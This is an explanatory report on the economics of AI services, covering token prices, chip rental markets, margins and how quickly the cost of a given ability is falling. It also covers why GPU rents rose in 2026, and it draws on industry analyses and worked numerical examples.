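# Can falling compute costs make AI services profitable, or will rising demand push prices up?

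## Which prices are falling and which are rising?

AI services such as ChatGPT run on specialised chips in large data centres. Providers meter most use in tokens, the units of text that AI models read and write. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, while creating the model is called training.

The cost of producing a token has fallen for years, but chip-hour rent, the price of using one AI chip for one hour, rose in 2026. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost almost 40% more in March 2026 than in October 2025. Higher rent can help companies that own chips while hurting those that rent them.

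### From chip to finished task

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Training data matters little to the cost of answering a single request, so the prices to follow are those in the other four layers, each of which sells in its own unit.

*Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, describes Nvidia's dominance of the AI chip market. The buyers are mostly cloud companies. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, which they often buy with debt. Both pay for the chips upfront and have to earn the money back over the chips' working life.

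It does so by selling chip-hours. The largest customers are AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models and sell access to them.

AI developers in turn sell tokens. In late 2026 OpenAI charges business customers $2 per million input tokens for its GPT-6 Sol model and $10 per million output tokens. Cached input, meaning text that the model has recently processed and can reuse, costs $0.20 per million. Anthropic's most capable models cost more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 for input and $40 for output. A customer's average price per token depends on the mix of new input, cached input and output. For example, a GPT-6 Sol request with 20,000 tokens of new text, 80,000 tokens of cached text and an answer of 5,000 tokens would cost 4 cents, 1.6 cents and 5 cents for the three parts. The total is 10.6 cents for 105,000 tokens, or about $1.01 per million. The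 effective token price is this kind of average across all the models that customers use, after discounts. It can fall without any change in list prices if customers move work to cheaper models.

Applications sell finished tasks. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges 99 cents for each query that its AI agent Fin resolves, and nothing if the customer does not confirm that the answer worked, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. Unlike a seller of tokens, Intercom bears the risk that a query will take more tokens than usual, because it still receives 99 cents if the query takes ten times as many. AI developers that sell flat monthly subscriptions face much the same risk from their heaviest users.

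Frost and colleagues found that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon operate in most or all of the five layers, partly to supply themselves. When Google runs its own models in its own data centres, it pays no market rent for the chips, and their true cost is the rent an outside customer would have paid. Anthropic sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have AI products of their own.

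### How companies rent chips

The hourly price of renting a chip depends on what the renter commits to. An on-demand renter makes no commitment and pays a posted price for as long as it uses the machine, but its request fails if the cloud has no machine free. A reserved renter pays a lower price in return for committing to a fixed term. *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*, from Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, lists terms of one or three years. AWS sells guaranteed access to capacity separately from this discount, including blocks of time on clusters of AI chips.

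Amazon rents out spare machines at a spot price below the on-demand price, but it can take them back with two minutes' warning, as AWS's *Spot Instances* explains. It adjusts the spot price gradually with supply and demand. Spot rental works for batch jobs that can stop and restart, but is poorly suited to a chatbot.

Posted prices are a poor guide to scarcity. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud providers tend to hold on-demand prices steady for long periods and then change them in one jump, so between jumps the number of free machines changes instead. Most of the money goes through privately negotiated contracts. Smaller AI developers and other businesses typically sign for one to three years. The largest AI developers sign for four or five years, in blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts, which SemiAnalysis equates to roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. An index of one-year rents is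 therefore weak evidence of what a large AI developer pays this month under a five-year contract from an earlier year.

Many of the long contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave's customers generally buy on these terms, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and the company borrows against the contracts to pay for its equipment. These contracts move the risk of idle chips from the cloud provider to the customer. An AI developer that commits to $3 an hour but uses only half the hours effectively pays $6 for each hour it uses. If market rents double, though, the developer still pays $3 an hour until the contract expires.

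### Gross margin, operating margin and full cost

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Operating margin is the share left after all running costs, including research and training. Suppose an AI developer takes in $100, spends $60 on serving customers, $50 on research and training, and $20 on sales and administration. Its gross margin is 40% and its operating margin is minus 30%. People who disagree about whether AI "makes money" are sometimes only quoting different margins.

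Companies and analysts also classify costs differently. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) calculate one operating margin for OpenAI that excludes research costs, to see whether running existing models pays for itself. They count computing for free users as a cost of serving. A company could instead book it as marketing, which would raise its gross margin but leave its operating margin unchanged.

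The problem is worse for clouds. CoreWeave includes power, data-centre rent and site staff in its "cost of revenue", but it puts the depreciation of its servers (the gradual write-off of their purchase price) under "technology and infrastructure". A gross margin calculated from CoreWeave's cost of revenue therefore leaves out the chips. For an AI developer that rents chips, they are most of the cost of serving, so the two companies' gross margins are not comparable.

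At an operating margin of zero, revenue still does not cover the full cost of AI, which consists of serving, a share of training, research and overheads, and the return that lenders and shareholders require on their capital.

### The two formulas

Two relations connect rent to the price of a finished task:

*Cost per token = chip-hour rent ÷ tokens produced per chip-hour*

*Cost per task = tokens used × cost per token*

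In practice, people quote the cost per million tokens and measure a chip's output in tokens per second, so the first formula becomes rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second). SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* uses this formula for its InferenceX benchmark, but replaces rent with the owner's hourly cost of buying and running the chip. In a shortage, rent can be well above that cost, so a token from the same chip costs a tenant more than it costs the owner.

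In a hypothetical example, an older chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second, while a newer one rents for $6 an hour and produces 6,000.

| | Older chip | Newer chip |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Tokens per second | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Tokens per hour | 7.2 million | 21.6 million |
| Cost per million tokens, full use | $0.42 | $0.28 |
| Cost per million tokens, 50% utilisation | $0.83 | $0.56 |
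| Task of 0.5 million tokens, full use | $0.21 | $0.14 |
| Task of 5 million tokens, full use | $2.08 | $1.39 |

The newer chip rents for twice as much as the older one but produces three times as many tokens, so each token costs a third less. Its rent could rise to $9 before its tokens cost as much as the older chip's. NVIDIA's comparison of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, with the later Blackwell generation shows the same pattern, with a larger difference. It lists Hopper at 90 tokens a second and $4.20 per million tokens, and Blackwell at 6,000 tokens a second and $0.12 per million. Under the formula, those figures imply an hourly cost of about $1.36 for Hopper and $2.59 for Blackwell. NVIDIA sells these chips, and a different workload or response speed would give a different ratio.

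A chip's output depends on how many requests it processes together, as well as on its hardware. Erdil (2025) explains why in *Inference economics of language models*. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) from memory, and one reading can serve a whole batch of requests. In the simplest version of Erdil's analysis, doubling the batch halves the chip time per token until the batch is so large that the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that size, a bigger batch slows every answer without reducing the chip time per token.

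Faster answers also cost more to produce. An operator can split a model across more chips to speed up each answer, but the chips spend more of their time waiting for one another. Under Erdil's simplified assumptions, for a model large enough to need many chips, the fastest answer takes about three times as much chip time per token as the cheapest. OpenAI charges twice its standard token price for Fast mode on recent models and six times for Ultrafast, though the markup may exceed the extra cost.

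The first formula divides by utilisation, the share of a chip's available time or capacity used for paid work. At 50% utilisation, a million tokens cost $0.83 on the older chip, up from $0.42 at full use, and $0.56 on the newer chip. The newer chip has to stay above two-thirds utilisation to produce tokens at a lower cost than an older chip in full use.

The effect can be far larger than a doubling. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, on two H100s and varied only the rate at which requests arrived. A million output tokens cost $0.87 at 25 requests a second and $15.25 at one request a second. Answers were about 256 tokens long, so at the lower rate the operator paid for the whole machine to produce only about 256 tokens a second. The chip's activity meter can read high even then, so it doesn't measure utilisation in the economic sense. Large AI developers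 pool requests from millions of users and are presumably far from Patil's worst case. They are also unlikely to reach 100% utilisation, since demand varies through the day and they need spare capacity for the peaks.

The second formula includes the number of tokens a task uses. Models use more tokens per task when they reason at length before answering or work through many steps as agents. OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning effort leaves a model's token price unchanged but can increase the number of tokens, and therefore the bill. In the invented example, a task that grows from 0.5 million tokens on the older chip to 5 million on the newer one goes from $0.21 to $1.39, even though each token is a third cheaper. Any increase in tokens of more than half would have made the task more expensive.

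Larger tasks can raise chip rents because they use more chip time. The small task occupies the older chip for about 250 seconds, while the large task occupies the newer chip for about 830 seconds, even though the newer chip is three times as productive. If customers run as many tasks as before, they need more than three times as many chip-hours, and rent rises if the supply of chips cannot keep up. Token prices can therefore fall in the same year that chip rents rise.

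### Four competing claims

People who follow the industry draw at least four different conclusions from these price changes. More than one can be true at once because they concern different parts of the supply chain. For example, a neocloud may profit from a shortage in the same month that price competition wipes out an AI developer's savings.

Sevilla and colleagues list cheaper compute among several routes to profitability, because better algorithms could make models many times cheaper to run each year. For this to work, the cost of a task has to fall faster than the price customers pay for it. Falling token costs alone do not guarantee that.

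Others expect scarcity to raise prices. SemiAnalysis argued in 2026 that chip rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. It reasoned that if AI tools return five or ten times what they cost, buyers will accept large price increases before they cut back. Economists call this low price elasticity, meaning that a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity bought by less than 1%. AI developers facing higher rents would have to charge more for tokens or accept lower margins. The argument depends heavily on the assumed rate of return, for which SemiAnalysis offers mainly its own experience with AI tools, and the firm also helps to arrange chip rentals.

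A third possibility is that competition passes the savings on to customers. A frontier model, one of the most capable on sale, may keep its lead for only a few months before a rival matches it, and a developer that keeps its prices up while its costs fall risks losing customers. Sevilla and colleagues take this risk seriously but point out that markets with few sellers often support high profits, and that developers can settle into separate niches. Whether developers keep the savings depends more on how many sellers remain at the frontier, and how easily customers can switch between them, than on the cost of chips.

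The last claim is that too few customers can pay the full cost. CoreWeave warns investors that its opportunity may prove smaller than expected if businesses adopt AI less broadly than it anticipates. Such warnings are routine in American annual reports, so this one shows that the company recognises the risk, but not how likely it is. If a customer pays $1.50 for the invented task that costs $1.39 to serve, 11 cents remain for training, research, overheads and the return on capital. An AI developer with fixed costs in the billions needs either an enormous number of such customers or fewer who will pay much more.

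## How fast is the cost of producing a token falling, and why?

Between 2023 and 2026, the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, fell about 13-fold each year. But the list price of any one model barely changed once it was on sale, and the cost of running the most capable model available has tended to rise.

Outsiders rarely know what a token costs to produce, so nearly all published measurements use prices, which mix changes in cost with changes in sellers' profit margins. The causes of the decline are easier to separate. Some improvements make an existing model cheaper to run. Others replace it with a different model that does the same work for less, which lowers the cost of a given level of ability but not the cost of running the old model.

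### Making an existing model cheaper to run

Newer chips do more computation per dollar. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year. At that rate, the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by about 23% a year, much more slowly than token prices. NVIDIA's 35-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell is far larger because it is measured in tokens, so it can include gains from faster memory, better links between chips and newer software as well as raw computing speed.

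Cheaper electricity can explain very little of the fall in token costs. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) uses a mid-range estimate of 0.0005 watt-hours per output token and an American industrial power price of 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. On those figures, a million output tokens require about 4 cents of electricity, or about 0.4% of the $10 that GPT-6 Sol's users pay for them.

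Lower-precision arithmetic saves much more. Developers long stored each of a model's parameters as a 16-bit number. Rounding every parameter to 4 bits shrinks the model to a quarter of its size, so a chip can read it from memory in a quarter of the time, and recent chips also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. At 16 bits, a model with 671 billion parameters takes up about 1,340 gigabytes and needs 17 H100s just to store it. At 4 bits, it takes up about 340 gigabytes and fits on five. Rounding can reduce accuracy, so the cheaper version is not quite the same model. Further savings are also limited, because 4 bits can be halved only twice more before reaching 1.

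Batching spreads each reading of the parameters over many requests, which lowers the cost per token but slows each answer. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) at Winning Health, a Chinese health-software company, measured this trade-off by running 2,993 medical requests through several models on two Nvidia A800 chips. For one of the company's own models, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 128 cut the cost of the whole test from 61 cents to 17 cents, but slowed each user's answer from 31 tokens a second to 7. Going from 64 requests to 128 lowered the cost by only a tenth. The team wanted at least 20 tokens a second for clinical use, so it settled on 16 simultaneous requests, at 36 cents. An overnight job, which doesn't need fast answers, could have used 128 and cost about half as much.

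Caching avoids repeating work. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token, and the operator can store these and reuse them if the next request begins with the same text. This matters most for agents, which usually send the whole history of a task back to the model at each step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2.55 million input tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, the input would cost $5.10 without caching and 69 cents with it.

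Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to draft the next few tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. At small batch sizes, the check takes little longer than generating a single token, because the chip spends most of its time reading parameters either way. If the large model accepts three drafted tokens and adds one of its own, one pass produces four tokens. The standard method preserves the quality of the large model's answers. Speculative decoding saves less at large batch sizes, where the chip has little spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafts.

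### Getting the same ability from a cheaper model

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) calls this an 18-fold reduction in computation per token. That figure overstates the saving, because it compares DeepSeek-V3 with a hypothetical model that uses all 671 billion parameters for every token, and a developer could probably match DeepSeek-V3 with a much smaller ordinary model. The chips also have to hold every expert in memory, and a large batch of tokens will use most of the experts, so an operator needs many chips and heavy traffic to get the full benefit.

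Developers can also train a small model to do what once took a large one. In distillation, a large model writes out many worked solutions and the developer trains a smaller model to imitate them. Another method is to train a small model on far more text than would be sensible if training were the only expense. Appenzeller's *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), written for the venture-capital firm a16z, describes this extra training as a major reason that small models improved. The developer spends more on training once to save on every token afterwards, though the higher training cost offsets part of that saving.

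Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions that, even with distillation, a model below a certain size probably cannot be a capable general agent, however well its developer trains it. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark-based estimates may exaggerate how cheap the underlying ability has become.

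A newer model may also need fewer tokens to reach the same answer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% right in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the cost fell only about threefold, much less than the number of tokens, because each GPT-5.2 token cost more. Version 3.0 of Winning Health's model, which reasons at length, cost $2.60 to run through the medical test at 48 simultaneous requests. Version 3.5 used less than a quarter of the output tokens, cost 34 cents and scored higher.

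### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

The most quoted estimate is Appenzeller's, that prices fall tenfold a year. As Litowitz and colleagues summarise it, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 6 cents in late 2024. Appenzeller's list of causes included competition from open models, which squeezed sellers' margins, and he warned that the rate might slow. An early series from Epoch AI, by Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025), put the fall at 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For example, matching the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and 12 cents in December 2024.

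Both estimates are now out of date. They tracked the price of a token and ignored how many tokens each answer took, which mattered little until models began to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the model's prices at the time. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, looked for the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, returned to prices per token but covered much more of the market. He combined 21,024 list prices with 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate the average price at a given level of ability, and also tracked individual models' prices from month to month.

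| Measurement | What stays fixed | Period | What $100 of output costs a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Benchmark score, cheapest option | 2023 to 2026 | About $8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | $10 to $20 |
| Zhu | Estimated ability, average across models | January 2025 to July 2026 | About $60 |
| Zhu | The model itself | January 2025 to July 2026 | About $93 |

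The gap between $8 and $93 is mostly the difference between a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears and one who never switches. The savings come from new models. Half of the decline in Zhu's ability-adjusted index came in February and September 2025, when new releases included DeepSeek-R1 and small versions of GPT-5. The prices of models already on sale hardly changed in those months.

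Switching does not explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the single cheapest model above a minimum level of ability, and its price per token fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the minimum, which is still far slower than 13-fold. Part of the remaining gap is probably that Roodman's measure also captures shorter answers. The decline also slows as an ability ages. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology remove it. If so, some of the early price drop comes from shrinking profit margins.

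In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. But developers may have trained newer models on questions from old benchmarks, or on close copies of them. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine benchmarks he could test. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it lowered his estimate of the annual price decline from 40% to 29%, and the margin of error on the lower estimate included no decline.

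The decline in list prices may also have paused. Zhu found no fall in the ability-adjusted price from January to July 2026, though his margin of error is wide. But the effective price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September, according to data from Ramp, a corporate-spending platform, reported by Fortune (2026). Frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September, so some of the drop in price came from customers moving to cheaper models.

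Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the decline is technical by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Several companies usually sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of serving it. On the GPQA Diamond benchmark, the best-value open-weight models became 4.6 times cheaper a year. After removing the contribution of better chips, the researchers attributed a decline of about threefold a year to what they call algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

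That estimate has two weaknesses. The team removed a 30% annual fall in the cost of computing, but the Epoch AI estimate it cites is a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is only a 23% fall in cost. Using the smaller figure raises the algorithmic part from 3.2-fold to about 3.5-fold. The choice of models affects the result more. Across all open-weight models, instead of only the best-value ones, the price of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of just 1.2 a year, which better chips alone could explain. The team argues that sensible buyers choose from the best-value group, and that many other models serve purposes the benchmark does not measure. Other evidence makes a rate of about threefold a year plausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that it is close to the rate at which language models have become more efficient to train, and cites an older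 result in which the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition score halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold fall each year.

### List prices as evidence about costs

In a March 2026 paper, Du tries to derive a general law from list prices. The paper uses 62 historical price records from 2020 to 2026, training costs from an Epoch AI database, and the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many developers' models. The main result is a 600-fold fall, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about fourfold a year. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also far more capable than GPT-3, so the price of GPT-3's level of ability fell even faster.

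Du then sorted the historical records into three price tiers and fitted a steady exponential decline to each. Economy models, at under 50 cents per million input tokens, halved in price every 1.10 years, and mid-tier models, at 50 cents to $5, every 1.55 years. Both are faster than the two-year halving time that Du derives from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Flagship models, at more than $5, followed no steady path, and the fitted curve accounted for only 3% of the variation in their prices. The curves for the other tiers did not fit very well either, accounting for 19% of the variation for economy models and 31% for mid-tier ones.

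These half-lives are hard to interpret because the paper sorts models by price. If a developer replaces a $1 model with an equally good one at 30 cents, the new model enters the economy tier and the drop doesn't show up in the mid tier. The sorting is also inconsistent. The paper lists GPT-4 as a flagship but illustrates the mid tier's decline with a series that starts with GPT-4 at $30 and ends with GPT-4.1 at $2. If that series counted GPT-4 as a flagship, the flagship decline would probably look steeper and the mid-tier decline gentler. The half-lives therefore deserve little weight, but the broad contrast between cheap models and the most expensive ones probably holds, since other studies also find that the cost of the best models has not fallen.

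The inference from falling prices to falling costs is weaker. Du attributes 103.7% of the "cost reduction" to better software and model design, and minus 0.9% to chips. The 103.7% is a residual, the part that the measured inputs don't explain, so a seller halving its profit margin would add to it just as a better algorithm would. The paper also gives reasons to think that margins changed a lot. It places a turning point in May 2024, after which competition drove prices down faster, and 44 of the 60 prices in that test come after that point. If competition determined how fast prices fell in those years, the same prices cannot show that technology explains the whole decline.

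Du makes a similar argument about reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek released R1 at 55 cents, and Du concludes that the premium for reasoning reflected market power instead of cost. That may be right, but the two prices aren't enough to establish it, because R1 might have been much cheaper to run, or DeepSeek might have sold it at a loss. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it sets open-weight models against the whole market. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the best-value models became 11.7 times cheaper per year across the whole market and 4.7 times cheaper among open-weight models. The team attributes the difference to shrinking margins at companies with closed models, although the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

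List prices can also hide a fall in cost. A developer that improves its batching or its software can serve an existing model for less, but Zhu's data suggest that it seldom passes on much of the saving through that model's list price. If rents stay flat, the margin on the model grows until customers leave for a newer one. Large customers also often negotiate discounts that public price lists don't record. The 600-fold fall is therefore good evidence that buyers can get far more for their money than in 2020, but it doesn't reliably show how any seller's costs changed in a particular year.

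The paper also finds that, across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.432% higher price for using the model. At that elasticity, a model that costs ten times as much to train costs about 2.7 times as much to use. Du takes this as a sign that developers recover part of their training costs through token prices and spread the rest over more customers. A simpler explanation is that large models cost more to train and run, and that customers pay more for them because they are better. The result is at the usual threshold of statistical significance and falls short of it under a more cautious calculation. When Du compares models from the same seller and accounts for model size, the elasticity drops to 0.129, but that version has only 12 models from nine sellers, too few to be conclusive.

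### The best model on sale

A buyer who always wants the best model benefits little from this decline. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, GPT-4.5 cost $75 in February 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 in late 2026. These prices follow no steady trend, and they don't account for how many tokens each model uses.

Once Gundlach and colleagues counted those tokens, they found that the cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year up to November 2025. Token prices generally fell over the same period, but the new record holders were larger and reasoned at greater length. Costs rose on all three benchmarks, but I would not extrapolate the range because it is based on only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark.

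Some of the apparent progress in ability therefore comes from higher spending. Scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when the team held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming, perhaps because developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, to improve those skills without raising the cost of each answer as much.

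An ability that only the best model has one year is often available at a much lower price the next. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two, though by then the buyer may want something harder.

### Tokens and cost per task

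Reasoning models generate extra tokens for intermediate steps, which are often hidden from the user. Agents add text every time they call other software, read a result or correct a mistake, and all of it remains part of the model's input from then on. Long histories also make each token more expensive, because a standard model reads stored results for all the earlier tokens to produce the next one, and those results take up memory that the operator could otherwise use for a larger batch.

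In the medical test, Winning Health's reasoning model wrote 3.4 million output tokens, about ten times the 345,000 written by the company's earlier model of the same size. With 16 simultaneous requests for each model, the reasoning model cost $3.47 to run and the earlier one cost $0.36. The reasoning model scored 69.6 and the earlier one scored 65.5. Whether four extra points justify spending almost ten times as much depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

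The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last. He says reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so customers have to pay for more tokens every time they want the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each task needs its own tokens. Epoch AI agrees that difficult tasks often need more steps, but replies that the cost of any given task then falls quickly, by very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Both can be right, because a developer whose customers keep moving on to harder tasks will keep facing the burden even though it is temporary for each task.

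Direct measurements of cost per task are scarce, and those from 2026 disagree. Roodman's 13-fold decline is in the cost per benchmark question, so it accounts for the number of tokens used. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the output tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests and could not establish any decline at a given level of ability. His token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which he applied to earlier months. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models in the Epoch AI data behind a 13-fold estimate, so his result is too uncertain to contradict that estimate. Gundlach and colleagues measured the average cost of running a whole benchmark, regardless of score, and found it flat or rising. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

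For a business, the more useful number is the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that work. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per finished task, while one that costs $1.50 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs only $1.67. Benchmarks come with answers, so grading them costs almost nothing, but in most office work somebody has to check the result. If that takes ten minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time, checking adds $10 to every attempt, and a further fall in token prices would hardly change the total.

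## Why did AI chip rents rise in 2026 after two years of decline?

Tokens have become cheaper mainly because each one takes less chip time to produce. The price of chip time fell from 2023 until late 2025, rose for most of 2026 and began to slip in November. Rents rose because demand grew faster than cloud companies could install chips. Even a small shortfall could raise rents, because long contracts had already taken a big share of the chips off the market and other buyers had to outbid one another for the rest.

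### Two years of falling rents

During the 2023 rush for chips, renting an H100 on demand could cost about $8 an hour. By late 2025, many rented for close to $2. Contract prices fell less steeply, as the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows. Its composite index blends prices from large clouds, neoclouds and online marketplaces. The contract column gives the middle half of one-year contract prices.

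| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
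| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

Between late 2023 and October 2025, the composite fell by 57%, while the midpoint of the contract range fell by 43%. Part of the difference comes from posted prices that had long stayed high. Amazon cut the on-demand price of its H100 machines by about 44% in June 2025, probably catching up with prices that customers could already get elsewhere. In July, the composite, which gives hyperscalers extra weight, was 16% below its second-quarter level, but the midpoint for one-year contracts was only 5% lower.

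Rents fell in those years because cloud companies had plenty of chips and demand had not yet risen sharply. SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds competing on price to keep their machines busy before Nvidia's next generation arrived. Most of a chip's cost is its purchase price, so once the owner has paid that, any rent above the cost of electricity and upkeep is better than leaving the chip idle. Most observers expected H100 rents to drop much further once Blackwell chips, which produce tokens at lower cost, became common.

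### The reversal

The one-year contract price fell to a low of about $1.70 in October 2025. It passed $2 in late January 2026 and reached $2.35 in March, almost 40% above that low.

By then, on-demand machines had sold out for every type of chip, and customers would not give up the ones they had. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier. One-year contracts from that time cost roughly $2.50 to $3.40, so these customers may have paid well above the going rate to keep their machines, though longer contracts may have been cheaper.

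The newer B200, from the Blackwell generation, became scarce too. Its rent rose 24% in March, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to the indexes of the data company Silicon Data. Customers were competing for B200s at $14 an hour on Amazon's spot market, which is normally the cheap option. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

Cloud companies raised their prices and tightened their terms. In January Amazon raised prices by about 15% for its Capacity Blocks, which reserve AI chips in advance for a short period. CoreWeave raised prices by about 20% and lengthened its minimum terms, and Nebius raised prices in May and again in October. Providers could also ask for larger prepayments and choose start dates that suited them. Waiting benefited them because a cluster rented out a month later would probably bring in more.

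Rents rose for older chips too. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who runs Silicon Data, said on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen 15% to 20% since January for the B200, H100 and A100. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, two generations before Blackwell.

In June Silicon Data's head of research still described the increases as modest, but rents rose fastest in the autumn. Ornn, which publishes indexes of completed rental deals, put the rent for a B200 chip at $9.07 an hour in late November, 48% higher than in late August even after a recent dip, according to the Chinese-language report *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). These figures imply that the rent rose from about $6.10 in late August to a peak of about $9.95 on November 8, an increase of more than 60% in under three months.

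### Why a small shortage can move rents so far

A cloud company that wants more capacity has to buy servers and find a building with enough power, which takes months at best. Until the machines arrive, extra demand can only raise the rent, which has to climb until enough buyers give up. How far it climbs depends on price elasticity. If elasticity is constant, and written as a positive number, then:

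*New rent ÷ old rent = (demand growth ÷ supply growth)^(1 ÷ elasticity)*

Suppose demand grows until buyers want 18% more chips at the old rent than are available. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, rent rises by only 9%, because many buyers drop out as it increases. At an elasticity of 1, rent rises by 18%, and at 0.5 it rises by 39%, which is close to the increase in one-year H100 contract rents between October 2025 and March 2026. The true elasticity is uncertain, but if demand is as insensitive to price as SemiAnalysis believes, a shortfall of less than a fifth could account for the whole increase.

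Long contracts magnify the effect. In a hypothetical market of 100 chips, 80 are under contracts with years to run. If demand at the old rent grows by 5%, to 105 chips, the extra buyers have to compete for the 20 uncommitted chips, where demand has grown by 25%. At an elasticity of 0.5, rent on those 20 chips would rise by 56%, while customers with long contracts would keep paying the old price.

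The real market had much the same structure. The largest AI developers had long contracts for huge clusters, many of which were still coming into service. In the meantime, these developers rented more chips on shorter terms, competing with much smaller companies. They also renewed their existing H100 and H200 contracts, which kept those chips off the market.

Supply also grew more slowly than cloud companies had planned. Memory prices rose so fast in January that server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

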